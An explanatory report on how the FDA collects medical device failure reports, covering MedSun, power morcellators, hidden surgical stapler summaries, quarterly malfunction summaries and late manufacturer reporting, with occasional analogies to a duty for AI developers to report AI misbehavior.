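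According to the GAO, the FDA received 0.045 reports per hospital before MedSun. MedSun hospitals each send about 7.5 a year. Taken at face value, that is an increase of more than 160-fold.

The real increase was probably much smaller. The GAO doesn't explain where the 0.045 comes from, but dividing 3,200 reports a year by the "over 70,000 regulated facilities" in its 1997 audit gives almost the same number. Most of those facilities would have been nursing homes, clinics and the like. If the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals had sent all 3,200 reports, the earlier rate would have been about 0.5 per hospital and the increase about 14-fold.

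The MedSun hospitals also differ from other hospitals. MedSun recruited hospitals with 100 beds or more, according to Drug Topics' *FDA strengthens medical device monitoring*, and larger hospitals use more devices. Hospitals that agreed to join may already have cared more about reporting. A fair test would have compared the same hospitals before and after joining, or chosen members at random from a list of volunteers.

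Even so, these explanations are unlikely to account for all of a 14-fold difference. The comparison suggests that hospitals notice many more problems than they normally report, and that training, an easy form and a person who replies can get them to report more. It can't show which of these mattered most or how many injuries the extra reports prevented. But the GAO notes that MedSun reports have often been the FDA's first signal of a problem, and that more than 90 percent of participants said the program had made their facilities safer.

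MedSun still operates, with over 300 member facilities in May 2026 (FDA, 2026) and a newsletter published this December. Congress envisioned in 1997 that a representative group of facilities could report in place of all the others, but the FDA has never issued the regulation needed to end the others' duty to report.

### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is a spinning blade in a tube. Surgeons use it to cut tissue into pieces that fit through a small incision, which usually means a quicker recovery than open surgery. The FDA cleared the first one in 1991, and in 1995 it cleared the first one specifically for removing fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus. But a growth that looks like a fibroid is occasionally a cancer called a sarcoma, which is hard to diagnose before surgery. Cutting it up can scatter cancerous tissue through the abdomen and make the patient much less likely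 to survive.

According to the GAO's *Medical Devices* (2017), the FDA had known since 1991 that the device could spread tissue, but it believed hidden cancers were rare. Published estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 women. The agency first heard of a case in November 2013 and received its first adverse event reports that December, when *The Wall Street Journal* published an article about the case.

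The patient was Amy Reed, an anesthesiologist who had the procedure at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in October 2013. Another woman, Erica Kaitz, had it there more than a year earlier and died of metastatic cancer in December 2013. The hospital had not reported Kaitz's case to the FDA before Reed's operation, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*. A spokeswoman later said hospital officials hadn't considered the two cases reportable, because "the device functioned as expected".

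That answer would have been correct under the malfunction rule, because the morcellators had cut and removed tissue exactly as intended. The presumption of recurrence doesn't help either, since it applies only after a malfunction. A duty to report AI misbehavior could have a similar gap if it covered only conduct that goes against the developer's intentions or exceeds the model's authorized limits. A model could act as its developer intended, within its authorized limits, and still be dangerous because the developer had misjudged the risk.

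Unlike the malfunction rule, the duty to report deaths and serious injuries applies even when the device worked properly. In November 2014 the FDA said explicitly that the spread of a hidden cancer by a morcellator was a reportable serious injury. Doctors had not generally seen it that way. Marcia Crosse, who directed the GAO's health care team, told Ong in *Marcia Crosse* that hospitals were used to reporting devices that broke during surgery, but not those that worked properly and still caused harm.

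It is also unclear what a useful report of a harmless case would have contained. In most operations the scattered tissue was benign, and a report of each one would have added nothing to what the FDA already knew. The agency needed to know how many supposed fibroids were cancers, and finding that out required a study. The first reports mattered because they prompted it to review research from 1980 to 2011. In April 2014 it estimated that about 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery had a hidden sarcoma. One professional society objected to the method and preferred an estimate between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000. The FDA could have made a similar estimate before Reed's operation.

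The FDA then moved fairly quickly. It discouraged the use of morcellators for fibroids that same month, and in November 2014 it warned against using them in most fibroid patients and recommended a boxed warning on the label. One study of more than 500 hospitals found that the use of morcellators in minimally invasive hysterectomies fell from 13.5 percent to under 3 percent. By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of morcellators spreading hidden cancer, only five of them about events after the November 2014 warning. Hospitals and other user facilities had sent fewer than 2 percent of these reports.

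In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals. It chose hospitals where it knew of events involving morcellators or duodenoscopes, flexible tubes passed down the throat that had spread infections between patients. Twelve of the 17 had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. At Massachusetts General Hospital, inspectors found delays of 10 and 18 months in reporting two deaths.

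The FDA picked hospitals where it suspected missing reports, so the result of 12 out of 17 can't be applied to hospitals nationwide. But Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, believed these hospitals were not unique. The agency imposed no penalties, and Shuren acknowledged that it had not enforced universal reporting by hospitals.

### Not noticing, not reporting and not acting

Reporting systems can fail because nobody notices a problem, because those who notice it don't report it, or because nobody acts on the reports, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

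A surgeon who used a morcellator might never learn that it had spread a cancer, because the patient could fall ill months later and see another doctor. Penalties for failing to report would not have helped in such a case, but a registry that followed patients after surgery might have. In December 2015, one such registry began enrolling women treated for fibroids.

According to KFF Health News, Huntington Memorial Hospital in California noticed a problem but did not report a patient's death to the FDA or the manufacturer. The patient died after a duodenoscope procedure, and test results indicated an infection probably related to 14 others from contaminated scopes. Enforcement or training could have led the hospital to report the death.

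Better compliance would have added to the backlog of 48,900 malfunction reports. To clear it, the FDA needed more staff, better software or fewer repetitive reports. Late reporting by manufacturers, which still appears in recent data, further delays any action by the agency.

A legal duty to report directly addresses only one of these failures, the silence of people who already know about a problem. A regulator also can't easily tell from its own database whether people are staying silent or don't know. For 18 years after the FDA cleared the first morcellator for fibroids, it had no reports of the device spreading hidden cancers. It would have had none whether the device was safe, doctors had missed the connection, or hospitals had kept quiet. The auditors in the 1986 survey could distinguish silence from ignorance because they started in the hospitals, asked staff what had gone wrong, and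 then looked for the reports.

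## Surgical staplers and the nonpublic summary reports

In the mid-1990s the FDA was receiving more malfunction reports than it could enter into its database. So on July 31, 1997, it offered the manufacturers of 12 types of device an exemption from individual reporting if they sent quarterly summaries instead. This program, called Alternative Summary Reporting, lasted until 2019, and for most of that time the public could not see the summaries.

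### How summary reporting began

Larry Kessler, the FDA official who made the offer, later explained its origins in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 investigation by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News). After scandals over underreporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month for about 15 people to review. Many were so similar that Kessler called reading them one by one "mind-numbing." Reviewers could quickly scan a spreadsheet for new problems and for spikes in familiar ones.

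MD+DI's *Some Manufacturers to Replace MDRs with Summary Reports* (1997) put the expected reduction at up to 27,000 reports a year, equal to more than a quarter of all the reports the FDA received in 1997.

The legal basis was section 803.19 of the MDR regulation, which lets the FDA grant exemptions from any of the reporting requirements, approve alternatives to them, or change how often a company reports. The conditions of the approval then replace the ordinary reporting duty, according to FindLaw's *Are there exemptions, variances, or alternative forms of adverse event reporting requirements?* A company with an exemption could therefore comply with the malfunction rule by listing a malfunction in a quarterly summary. It still had to investigate every complaint and keep a file on it. The FDA could ask for a full report of any event in a summary and could revoke the exemption.

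The first 12 device types included catheters, breast implants, mechanical heart valves, dental implants and pacemaker electrodes. In the FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997), the agency reasoned that companies had reported the eligible events for years and that it already knew them well. Companies still had to send individual reports of:

- deaths, except some involving mechanical heart valves that had been in place for at least five years
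- events that required a five-day report
- explosions and fires
- a single event or failure that caused several serious injuries
- confirmed failures of pacemaker electrodes
- events involving a class III device in its first two years after approval
- events that the manufacturer considered unusual, unique or uncommon

The last item gave companies a lot of discretion. An inspector can check whether a patient died or a device caught fire, but "unusual" depends on what the company has seen before and how closely it has looked.

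### What one line left out

At first, companies sent only totals for each model. From October 1999, the FDA asked for one line per event. Each line gave the company's complaint number, the device model, the date the company learned of the event, and a letter indicating death, injury or malfunction. It also included codes for the device's problem, the effect on the patient, the results of any tests and the company's conclusion.

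An individual report also has room for a written account of what happened, the patient's age and sex, and the device's lot number. Without the account and the lot number, a reviewer can't tell whether a stapler jammed before the surgeon cut anything or halfway through a blood vessel, or whether forty jammed staplers came from the same batch. The manufacturer could look up both in its files, but the FDA would have had to ask for them, and the codes in a summary report gave it little reason to ask.

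One of the codes the FDA added for the program meant that the problem was already known and the company would not evaluate the device. Skipping the evaluation saves work if every jam has the same cause, but a company that stops examining jammed staplers won't find out when they start jamming for a new reason.

### A stapler jams in Pittsburgh

A surgical stapler for internal use cuts through tissue and seals it with staples. Surgeons use it to remove part of an organ or join two pieces of bowel, often through small incisions. It is faster than stitching by hand. The FDA had put it in class I, the lowest-risk category.

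When the FDA reviewed a sample of 195 malfunction reports in 2019, the most common problems were malformed staples or staple lines (31.8 percent), staples that were missing or did not form a line (19.5 percent), and staplers that stuck, locked or jammed (15.9 percent), according to MedTech Dive. The harm depends largely on where the stapler is when it fails. The surgeon may lose only a few minutes if it jams before cutting, but the patient can bleed to death if it cuts a large vein without sealing it. In 2018 a stapler misfired during Mark Levering's liver surgery in Ohio, his surgeon later testified. Levering needed 22 minutes of CPR and suffered a brain injury. The manufacturer, Covidien, denied that its stapler was defective or had caused the injury.

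The FDA added stapler malfunctions to the summary program in 2001. The Gray Sheet's *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting* had announced that stapler and ventilator malfunctions would become eligible early that year. Kessler said staplers had been an easy choice because there were so many malfunctions.

Some years later, Douglas Kwazneski was helping another surgeon remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar cases and, he told Kaiser Health News, "there was nothing." He surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2013 he published an article about the "unacknowledged" problem, still unaware of the summary reports.

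The FDA's review of the literature found a median malfunction rate of 1.8 percent, while up to 73 percent of surgeons in some surveys had experienced a malfunction. These figures are consistent. If 1.8 percent of operations involve a malfunction, a surgeon who performs 100 of them has about an 84 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.982^100). Most surgeons would then have seen a stapler malfunction, but few would have seen enough to notice a pattern, which is the problem a shared database is meant to solve.

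Surgeons also had little reason to report to the FDA themselves. Alexander Krupnick, a lung transplant surgeon who advised the agency on staplers in 2019, said he had sometimes chosen to "chew out" the company's sales representative instead, according to MedTech Dive. A complaint to the representative was enough to trigger the manufacturer's duty to report, but if the company had an exemption, it could report the complaint as a line in a spreadsheet that other surgeons couldn't see.

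### Counting the stapler reports

In 2016 Covidien, owned by the device company Medtronic, filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and put nearly 10,000 more incidents in the nonpublic summaries. MAUDE therefore included fewer than one in 100 of the stapler incidents Covidien reported that year.

Staplers were a small part of the program. Kaiser Health News found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million events to the FDA in nonpublic summaries since the start of 2016. The summaries covered about 100 types of device, including ventilators and balloon pumps that help the heart. The FDA declined to provide the full list.

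The investigation appeared on March 7, 2019. The next day the FDA told health care providers in a letter that it had received more than 41,000 individual reports about surgical staplers and staples. In May it gave its advisers a total of 109,997 for the same devices, often rounded to 110,000. *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*, from ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, breaks down the May figure.

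| | March 2019: individual reports, January 2011 to March 2018 | May 2019: individual and nonpublic summary reports, January 2011 to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | About 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | More than 32,000 | 98,404 |
| Total | More than 41,000 | 109,997 |

The two totals differ by about 69,000. More than 56,000 of these were malfunctions from the nonpublic summaries, according to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The other 13,000 or so were probably individual reports from the last nine months of 2018, which the March figure did not cover.

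Thirteen thousand reports in nine months is about three times the earlier monthly rate, but that doesn't mean staples became less reliable. Medtronic's exemption for staples ended in mid-2017. Kaiser Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers* reports that the company's public reports about them rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. A researcher who didn't know about the exemption could easily have mistaken the change in reporting rules for an increase in failures.

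The 41,000 public reports far outnumber Covidien's 84 because they cover every manufacturer over more than seven years and include reports filed under "staples." Experts told Kaiser Health News that the "staples" and "staplers" labels described the same problem. MAUDE therefore held more relevant reports than a search for staplers alone would show, but it still lacked more than half of the malfunctions.

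Deaths still appeared in the public record, because companies could not put them in stapler summaries. The program mainly kept from the public the failures that, as far as the companies knew, had not seriously hurt anyone. The malfunction rule adds these failures to a reporting system, but people who used staplers could not see most of the reports about them.

### Known to whom?

The FDA's defense was that it already understood the risks in the summaries. When the program ended, Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the agency's device center, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the labeling often described these risks already. He added that summaries left reviewers free to look for new or poorly understood risks.

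Summary reporting has much in its favor. A reviewer can sort a spreadsheet of 10,000 jammed staplers by model and month in a few minutes, whereas 10,000 full reports are useless if they sit in a backlog like the one in the mid-1990s.

The companies also had a good defense. Covidien said in court records that the FDA had invited it to report stapler malfunctions in summaries. Bexis (2023), a lawyer who writes from the defense side of device lawsuits, argues that companies in the program did exactly what the agency wanted, and describes a case in which a court found that using the program was not deceptive.

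But none of this explains why the summaries had to be secret. The FDA said it didn't publish them because their format was incompatible with MAUDE, but in 2019 it posted them as separate files. In 2017 it had begun requiring a companion report in MAUDE with the number of events in each summary, so it could have published at least the totals much sooner. When the program was new, the agency published the list of exempt devices, and Kessler was surprised to learn that it no longer did.

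Members of the public could request the summaries under the Freedom of Information Act, but an answer could take up to two years, and they first had to know the summaries existed. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told Kaiser Health News he had never heard of the program. ECRI's leading device experts hadn't heard of it either, and neither had Matthew Baretich, an engineer who regularly scanned the public reports to help Denver-area hospitals choose equipment.

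The secrecy could also distort competition. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said a sales representative could print out the public reports about a rival's product and leave out any reports filed elsewhere. Ethicon, the other major stapler maker, said it had not used the exemption for staplers. A surgeon comparing the two brands in MAUDE would have seen most of one company's malfunctions and very few of the other's.

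The efficiency argument also implies that the agency would act on the reports it received. In 2004 S. Lori Brown, then at the FDA, wrote in a surgical journal that companies had reported more than 5,100 stapler malfunctions or injuries in the first 28 months of summary reporting. Brown called 112 publicly reported deaths between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern." Staplers stayed in class I for another 17 years. The FDA said in its March 2019 letter that it was still analyzing the summaries from 2011 onward.

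The agency can't have reviewed 41,000 individual reports overnight, so it must have been working on staplers before the story came out. The deaths were public the whole time and did not lead to tighter rules either, so publishing the summaries earlier might not have changed what the FDA did. But it would have let surgeons see how often others had the same trouble, and keep sutures ready.

Breast implants also raise doubt about whether a company can reliably recognize an event that isn't well known. Implant makers put more than 350,000 injuries into summaries, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Some textured implants have since been linked to a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Patients who sued one maker, Allergan, alleged that at least one lymphoma case had gone into the summaries, although severe or unexpected events did not belong there.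 Allergan denied a similar allegation in a case brought by investors. The FDA acknowledges that some companies kept putting ineligible events into summaries and that it revoked some exemptions as a result. An exemption for "known" kinds of AI misbehavior would have the same weakness, because the developer would decide which of its model's failures were already known.

### The program ends and staplers move to class II

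The FDA had already revoked most of the exemptions in 2017, as it prepared a newer program of public quarterly malfunction summaries. Staplers lost their eligibility for the older program in February 2019, shortly before the investigation appeared. In June the agency formally ended that program and revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers, which made dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. On the same day it released the summaries from 1999 to 2019. It had granted 108 exemptions in all.

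Reclassifying staplers took longer. In April 2019, the FDA proposed moving staplers for internal use into class II, and an advisory panel unanimously agreed in May. Medtronic and a professional society of surgeons supported the change. Medtronic and Ethicon said they already treated their staplers as class II devices. The reclassification order took effect in October 2021.

Since then, companies have had to submit new staplers for internal use to the FDA for review before selling them. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) also requires performance data, tests of whether users can follow the labeling, and warnings. The agency had proposed a warning against stapling large blood vessels. Some panel members thought this intruded on surgeons' judgment, and the final version mentions only the aorta.

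The order also states that the FDA may rely only on publicly available scientific evidence when it reclassifies a device. Summaries kept inside the agency may therefore have been of little use in justifying tighter rules, even if its staff learned a lot from them.

### What researchers found in the files

The released files contain over six million records, but some are follow-ups to earlier ones. Cunningham and Kao (2024), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, put the number of events at 5.8 million, compared with 8.2 million in MAUDE over the same two decades. By that count, about 41 percent of the events that companies and others had reported were missing from the public database. The missing events came from 102 of the FDA's nearly 6,000 product codes.

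The data firm Pharm3r found that 44 percent of the devices in the files were implants, compared with 10 percent in MAUDE, according to Kaiser Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*. Devices in the files were also more likely than those in MAUDE to have been subject to the most serious kind of recall. The FDA had chosen devices that generated many similar reports, which implants may do because they stay in the body for years. Even so, the failure of an implant such as a pacemaker wire is harder to describe as "routine" than a leaky catheter.

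Dental implants were the biggest surprise, with more than two million problems. An FDA official called the number "very high" and said the agency was trying to learn from it. ECRI named misuse of surgical staplers its top health technology hazard for the following year and noted that most of the stapler reports had previously been unavailable to the public.

The files were less useful for learning what had happened to patients. Madris Tomes of Device Events, a former FDA manager, pointed out that a breast implant record might give only "biocompatibility" as the problem, so a reader couldn't tell whether the patient had lymphoma or needed a replacement. The FDA added codes for patients' problems in 2022, but it couldn't publish written accounts that the summaries had never included.

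Cunningham and Kao also used the release to study whether disclosure discourages new products. They compared device types that had nonpublic reports with those that had none, before and after 2019. A company's average yearly chance of introducing a new device of a given type was about 4.9 percent. After the release, that chance fell by about 2 percentage points in the affected types relative to the others, a drop of 41 percent. Cunningham and Kao think companies invested less because they could no longer keep bad news private.

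That would be a drawback of openness, but the evidence for it is weak so far. Before 2019, the affected device types had averaged more than six times as many new products as the comparison types, so the two groups were already different markets. The estimated decline was also smaller, and not statistically significant, for companies whose own reports had been hidden, though there were few of them. Some companies may instead have looked at their rivals' failures and decided against making a similar device, which could be good for patients. Cunningham and Kao plan to repeat the analysis with a more carefully chosen comparison group.

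## The report database since 2019

The FDA closed Alternative Summary Reporting in 2019. Its public replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, had begun on August 17, 2018. The program lets a company send one quarterly report covering many similar malfunctions, and the FDA publishes that report in MAUDE.

### Quarterly malfunction summaries

The idea of summary reporting goes back to the 2007 statute that called for quarterly summaries of malfunctions in lower-risk devices. The FDA was slow to act on the statute, and the program came instead from negotiations over user fees, which device companies pay toward the cost of FDA reviews. Citeline's *MDR Reporting* noted at the time that a draft of the fee agreement promised summary reporting for most devices, even though the agency was ignoring a weaker version that Congress had already ordered.

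According to Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*, the FDA wanted fewer individual reports and less paperwork for companies, while still getting enough detail to monitor the devices. The program also covers combination products, such as a device that delivers a drug, if the device is the main part.

The FDA uses product codes to decide which devices are eligible for summary reporting, and it generally excludes a new code for its first two years. The agency issued final guidance on the program in August 2024. Medtech Insight's *Final Guidance Details FDA’s Summary Reporting Program* describes the eligible companies as makers of many low-risk devices.

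A summary is due at the end of the month after each quarter. A company that learns of a malfunction on January 1 can therefore report it as late as April 30, 119 days later, instead of within the usual 30 days.

Companies in the program must still send individual reports of:

- deaths and serious injuries
- malfunctions that require a five-day report, and further ones of the same kind until the company has completed the remedy
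- malfunctions that are the subject of a recall the company has to report to the FDA, until the recall ends
- a type of malfunction that the company has not reported before for that device

The last condition improves on the older program, which asked companies to pick out events they considered "unusual." The FDA has a record of which types of malfunction a company has already reported. But the company still decides what counts as a type. It could file a pump that stops silently and a pump that stops with its alarm sounding under the same type, "pumping stopped," even though the silent failure is far more dangerous.

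Each summary covers one combination of brand, model and problem code, and lists the number of malfunctions. If 40 pumps of one model stop during a quarter, MAUDE may contain a single report listing 40 malfunctions. Counting reports would then give one stoppage instead of 40, so the event count in each summary has to be right.

### Exemptions that the FDA did not publish

Companies still file summary reports outside the quarterly program, under other exemptions. In November 2026 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published a study of these summaries. According to Kenner, its main finding was that device makers relied increasingly on summary reporting after the FDA said it had ended the practice, and that the agency allowed this through exemptions it never made public.

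The summaries often contained little information. In 57 percent, the company chose the code for an adverse event "without identified device or use problem," and in 38 percent it chose the code for insufficient information about the device problem. If no summary carried both codes, 95 percent identified no problem with the device.

These codes are much rarer in MAUDE as a whole. In openFDA's counts for early June to early October 2026, the first appeared 71,178 times and the second 17,327 times out of more than a million mentions of device problems, or at most about 7 percent and 2 percent. One report can carry several codes, so shares of mentions aren't quite the same as shares of reports, but that can't explain a gap this large.

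The first code can be accurate, because a manufacturer has to report a serious infection around an implant even if the implant worked exactly as designed. If the exemptions mostly covered injuries of this kind, the 57 percent figure would be less alarming. The 38 percent figure for the second code is harder to excuse. Hospitals sometimes throw a device away before anyone can examine it, but under the rule the manufacturer is still expected to make a good faith effort to find out what happened.

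Another 11 percent of the summaries wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the totals. That is a small number beside the two million or more reports the FDA receives each year, but the error could badly distort a particular device's record if one company repeated it.

Keeping the exemptions secret may do more damage than their effect on the report counts. A hospital engineer who sees fewer reports about a device can't tell whether the device has improved or its maker has switched to summary reports. Surgical staples had already caused the opposite confusion, when public reports jumped after Medtronic's exemption ended. The FDA could prevent this confusion by publishing a list of exemptions, as it did in the 1990s, and an AI regulator that granted exemptions could do the same at almost no cost.

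These percentages cover only the summaries that companies filed. They can't show whether a company that wrote "insufficient information" knew more, or how many events companies never put in a summary.

### How many reports arrive late

The best evidence on deadlines comes from *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025). The study used a sample of 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 1, 2019, and December 31, 2022. For each report, it measured the time from when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event to when the FDA received the report. About 65 percent of the reports concerned malfunctions.

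Manufacturers sent 71.0 percent of the reports within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates, so the data don't show whether they were on time.

The estimated share of late reports depends heavily on how reports with missing or invalid dates are counted. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the journal's press release, opens by stating that companies failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline. That figure is correct only if every report with a missing or invalid date was late. The number known to be late is 600,497, or about 13.5 percent of the total. Everhart and colleagues were more careful, concluding that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably" on time. The true share of late reports could be anywhere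 from 13.5 to 29 percent.

Lawful quarterly summaries can't account for most of the known delays, because the program allows delays of at most about four months and two-thirds of the late reports took more than six.

The press release also gives the number of late reports for each type of event, so readers can compare harmless failures with the rest.

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
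|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injuries | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunctions | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Companies were nearly twice as likely to be late in reporting a malfunction as in reporting a death, but only slightly more likely than in reporting an injury. So once a company has decided to report a malfunction, it seems to treat it about as urgently as an injury. The table can't show whether companies are as willing to report malfunctions as injuries.

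Late reports were more common for the most dangerous devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those about class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for class I. A failed implant may well take longer to investigate than a torn bandage, but under the rule a company can't delay its report until the investigation is finished.

The study probably misses some late reports too. MAUDE doesn't show which events required a report within five work days, according to MedTech Dive, so a company that took 25 days to report an urgent danger would have counted as on time. The researchers also relied on the manufacturers' own dates, and they could not determine why companies were late or whether the delays hurt any patients.

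### Becton Dickinson's service records

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports. The companies with the most late reports included Becton Dickinson, Medtronic, Dentsply, Abbott and Boston Scientific. The devices with the most included infusion pumps from Becton Dickinson, glucose monitors from Abbott and Dexcom, and insulin pumps from Medtronic.

Troy Kirkpatrick, a spokesman for Becton Dickinson, told MedTech Dive that the company's late reports came from a review after an inspection in March 2020. The company searched 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found. Kirkpatrick said these were not customer complaints that the company had held back, and that it had since improved its computer and quality systems.

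The reports would still be late under this explanation. The clock starts when any employee, even a repair technician, learns of a reportable event, so if a technician recorded in 2018 that a pump had stopped without an alarm, it would have started then. The regulation doesn't distinguish between a customer's complaint and a note by the company's own technician.

But the explanation changes what the count of late reports means. Many of them may reflect a company correcting an old failure, as a regulator would want. A competitor that never opened its old service records would have had no late reports from them and looked better in the study, while leaving the FDA knowing less. The same reports would also have appeared on time if a company had used the date when its safety staff found each record instead of the date when the technician wrote it.

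This is a problem for one of Everhart and colleagues' proposals, that the FDA publish a list of manufacturers or devices with several late reports. Such a list could discourage companies from looking through old records, though the FDA could reduce that risk by listing reports from a declared review separately. The researchers' other proposals are less likely to have this effect. They want the FDA to require the notification date on every electronic report, which would settle the status of the 15.5 percent, and to send warning letters and follow up on them. They argue that the deadline is feasible because most companies already report on time.

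Nor can one company's review explain the whole pattern. The manufacturers and devices outside the 54.8 percent still produced about 271,000 late reports.

AI developers would face the same question about when the reporting deadline starts to run. Their systems can log everything an AI agent does, so a record of misbehavior may exist for months before anybody reads it. A deadline that ran from the log entry would make developers responsible for searching their logs, while one that ran from when an employee noticed the entry would let them comply with the law without reading the logs at all.

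### Deaths in the malfunction category

A malfunction report should mean that the company knew of no death or serious injury connected with the failure. But companies often file patients' deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive's account of the study by Everhart and colleagues.

Some of these choices may be correct. A manufacturer has to report a death if its device may have caused or contributed to it. Suppose a pump stops for a minute while treating a patient with advanced cancer, and the patient dies two weeks later. The company could reasonably report a malfunction and mention the death only in the written account. That choice would be much harder to defend if the patient had died within the hour, but the company would still make the initial decision about how to classify the event.

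Deaths misfiled as malfunctions make the malfunction category look more useful as an early warning than it is, because some of the reports describe people who have already died. Misfiling can also delay a response. In the mid-2000s the FDA's analysts looked first at reports of certain deaths and other severe events, so a death filed as a malfunction could be left out of that first look if the analysts relied on the company's label.

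The misfiling also affects the table of late reports above. Its 13,587 deaths include only those that manufacturers classified as deaths, and a company slow to acknowledge a death may also be slow to report it. The 7.4 percent figure could therefore make manufacturers look more prompt than they are.

A researcher can find misfiled deaths only by reading the written accounts or searching them with software for phrases such as "patient expired." Neither method can find a death that the company left out or never heard about.

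### More than two million reports a year

From 2015 to 2019 the FDA received 5.1 million device reports, or about a million a year, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. The manufacturers' reports that Everhart and colleagues studied came in at about 1.3 million a year. The FDA now receives more than two million reports a year, and these cover an even larger number of failures because one summary report can cover many.

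Two million reports a year is about 8,000 each working day. Reading each one for five minutes would take roughly 167,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 90 people. In the 1990s the FDA had about 15 people for this work.

Most of these reports also don't establish the cause of the failure. In the 2015 to 2019 data, the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37 percent of cases. Some of these gaps are justified, since a surgeon won't remove a working implant for inspection. Still, an analyst reading a typical report learns what somebody complained about but has to guess whether other units have the same fault.

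Recent evidence about the FDA's staff comes mainly from its work on recalls. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the agency had too few people to oversee recalls efficiently, and that this could put lives at risk. The FDA monitors about 200,000 devices, and nearly 4,000 of them needed to be recalled between 2020 and 2024. According to MedTech Dive, the audit covered a period before the Department of Health and Human Services made sweeping staff cuts in February and April 2025. Recall oversight begins after somebody has identified a problem, so a shortage there doesn't prove a shortage of people reading reports. Still, an agency with too few people to oversee several hundred recalls a year probably also has too few to analyze two million reports.

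The recall figures also show roughly how many reports analysts have to sift through. The FDA received well over a thousand reports for every device recalled in those five years. Many recalls begin with a company's own tests, so the number of reports for each recall that began with reports must be higher.

Quarterly summaries make this work easier. According to Medical Device Developments' *Learn from failure*, the FDA sees the program as a way to detect possible safety problems efficiently and free up resources. The saving depends on the company sorting the malfunctions correctly and describing the problem in terms an analyst can use.

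Everhart and colleagues note that MAUDE often informs the FDA's safety actions. But a report of a harmless failure is one among a vast number of others. A company could follow the malfunction rule in full, and its report might still go a long time before anyone reads it carefully.

### Failures that nobody reports

Every study described so far began with reports that the FDA had received, so none can estimate how many reportable failures never reached the agency. That number matters more than any of the delays, because a report that arrives seven months late can still help somebody.

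The difficulty is that a total in MAUDE combines several unknowns:

reports = devices in use × failures per device × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

If reports about a pump double in a year, hospitals may have bought twice as many pumps, or the pumps may be failing twice as often. Nurses may also have become more alert to the problem, or the manufacturer more willing to report it. MAUDE records the reports but not which of these changes caused the increase. Publicity can increase reports without any change in the device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, an analysis of MAUDE reports about a treatment for high blood pressure, lists this effect, "stimulated reporting," among the database's limits. It adds that some events may appear more than once.

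The FDA receives few reports from anyone other than manufacturers, so it has little independent information about what manufacturers omit. Manufacturers file more than 95 percent of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts the share from US health facilities at about 0.5 percent and from voluntary reporters at about 0.7 percent. In Israel, medical institutions sent between 3.3 and 8.6 percent of reports. The difference doesn't necessarily mean Israeli hospitals are more diligent, because American manufacturers file so many malfunction reports that everyone else's share is smaller.

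Former sales representatives have alleged that some manufacturers don't report malfunctions because they want to avoid responsibility, according to ICIJ's *US government audit identifies ‘challenges’ in FDA’s monitoring of medical devices*. These allegations don't establish how often failures go unreported. To measure that, researchers could identify failures where devices are used, as the GAO did in its 1986 hospital survey, and then look for matching reports. They could also randomly sample manufacturers' service records and check which reportable failures had reached the FDA.

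The editorial that accompanied the study by Everhart and colleagues called instead for active surveillance, in which a regulator searches health records for signs of trouble rather than waiting for reports. In 2012, Congress told the FDA to build such a system for devices. The system depends on unique device identifiers, codes that link a product to the patient who received it. The FDA took nearly ten years to get identifiers onto most types of device. Hospitals and insurers still rarely enter them in their records, and the agency has no power to make them do so. Madris Kinard of Device Events told ICIJ that some hospitals record the identifiers for heart valves, but that nobody collects them for implanted surgical staples.

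The FDA has also been short of money for the system, which would cost an estimated $8 million a year. The agency asked for a $3 million increase for fiscal year 2024 and didn't get it, and device companies refused to let it spend their user fees on the system. When the GAO examined the effort, the work covered only two types of product: duodenoscopes and the surgical robots used in gallbladder removal.

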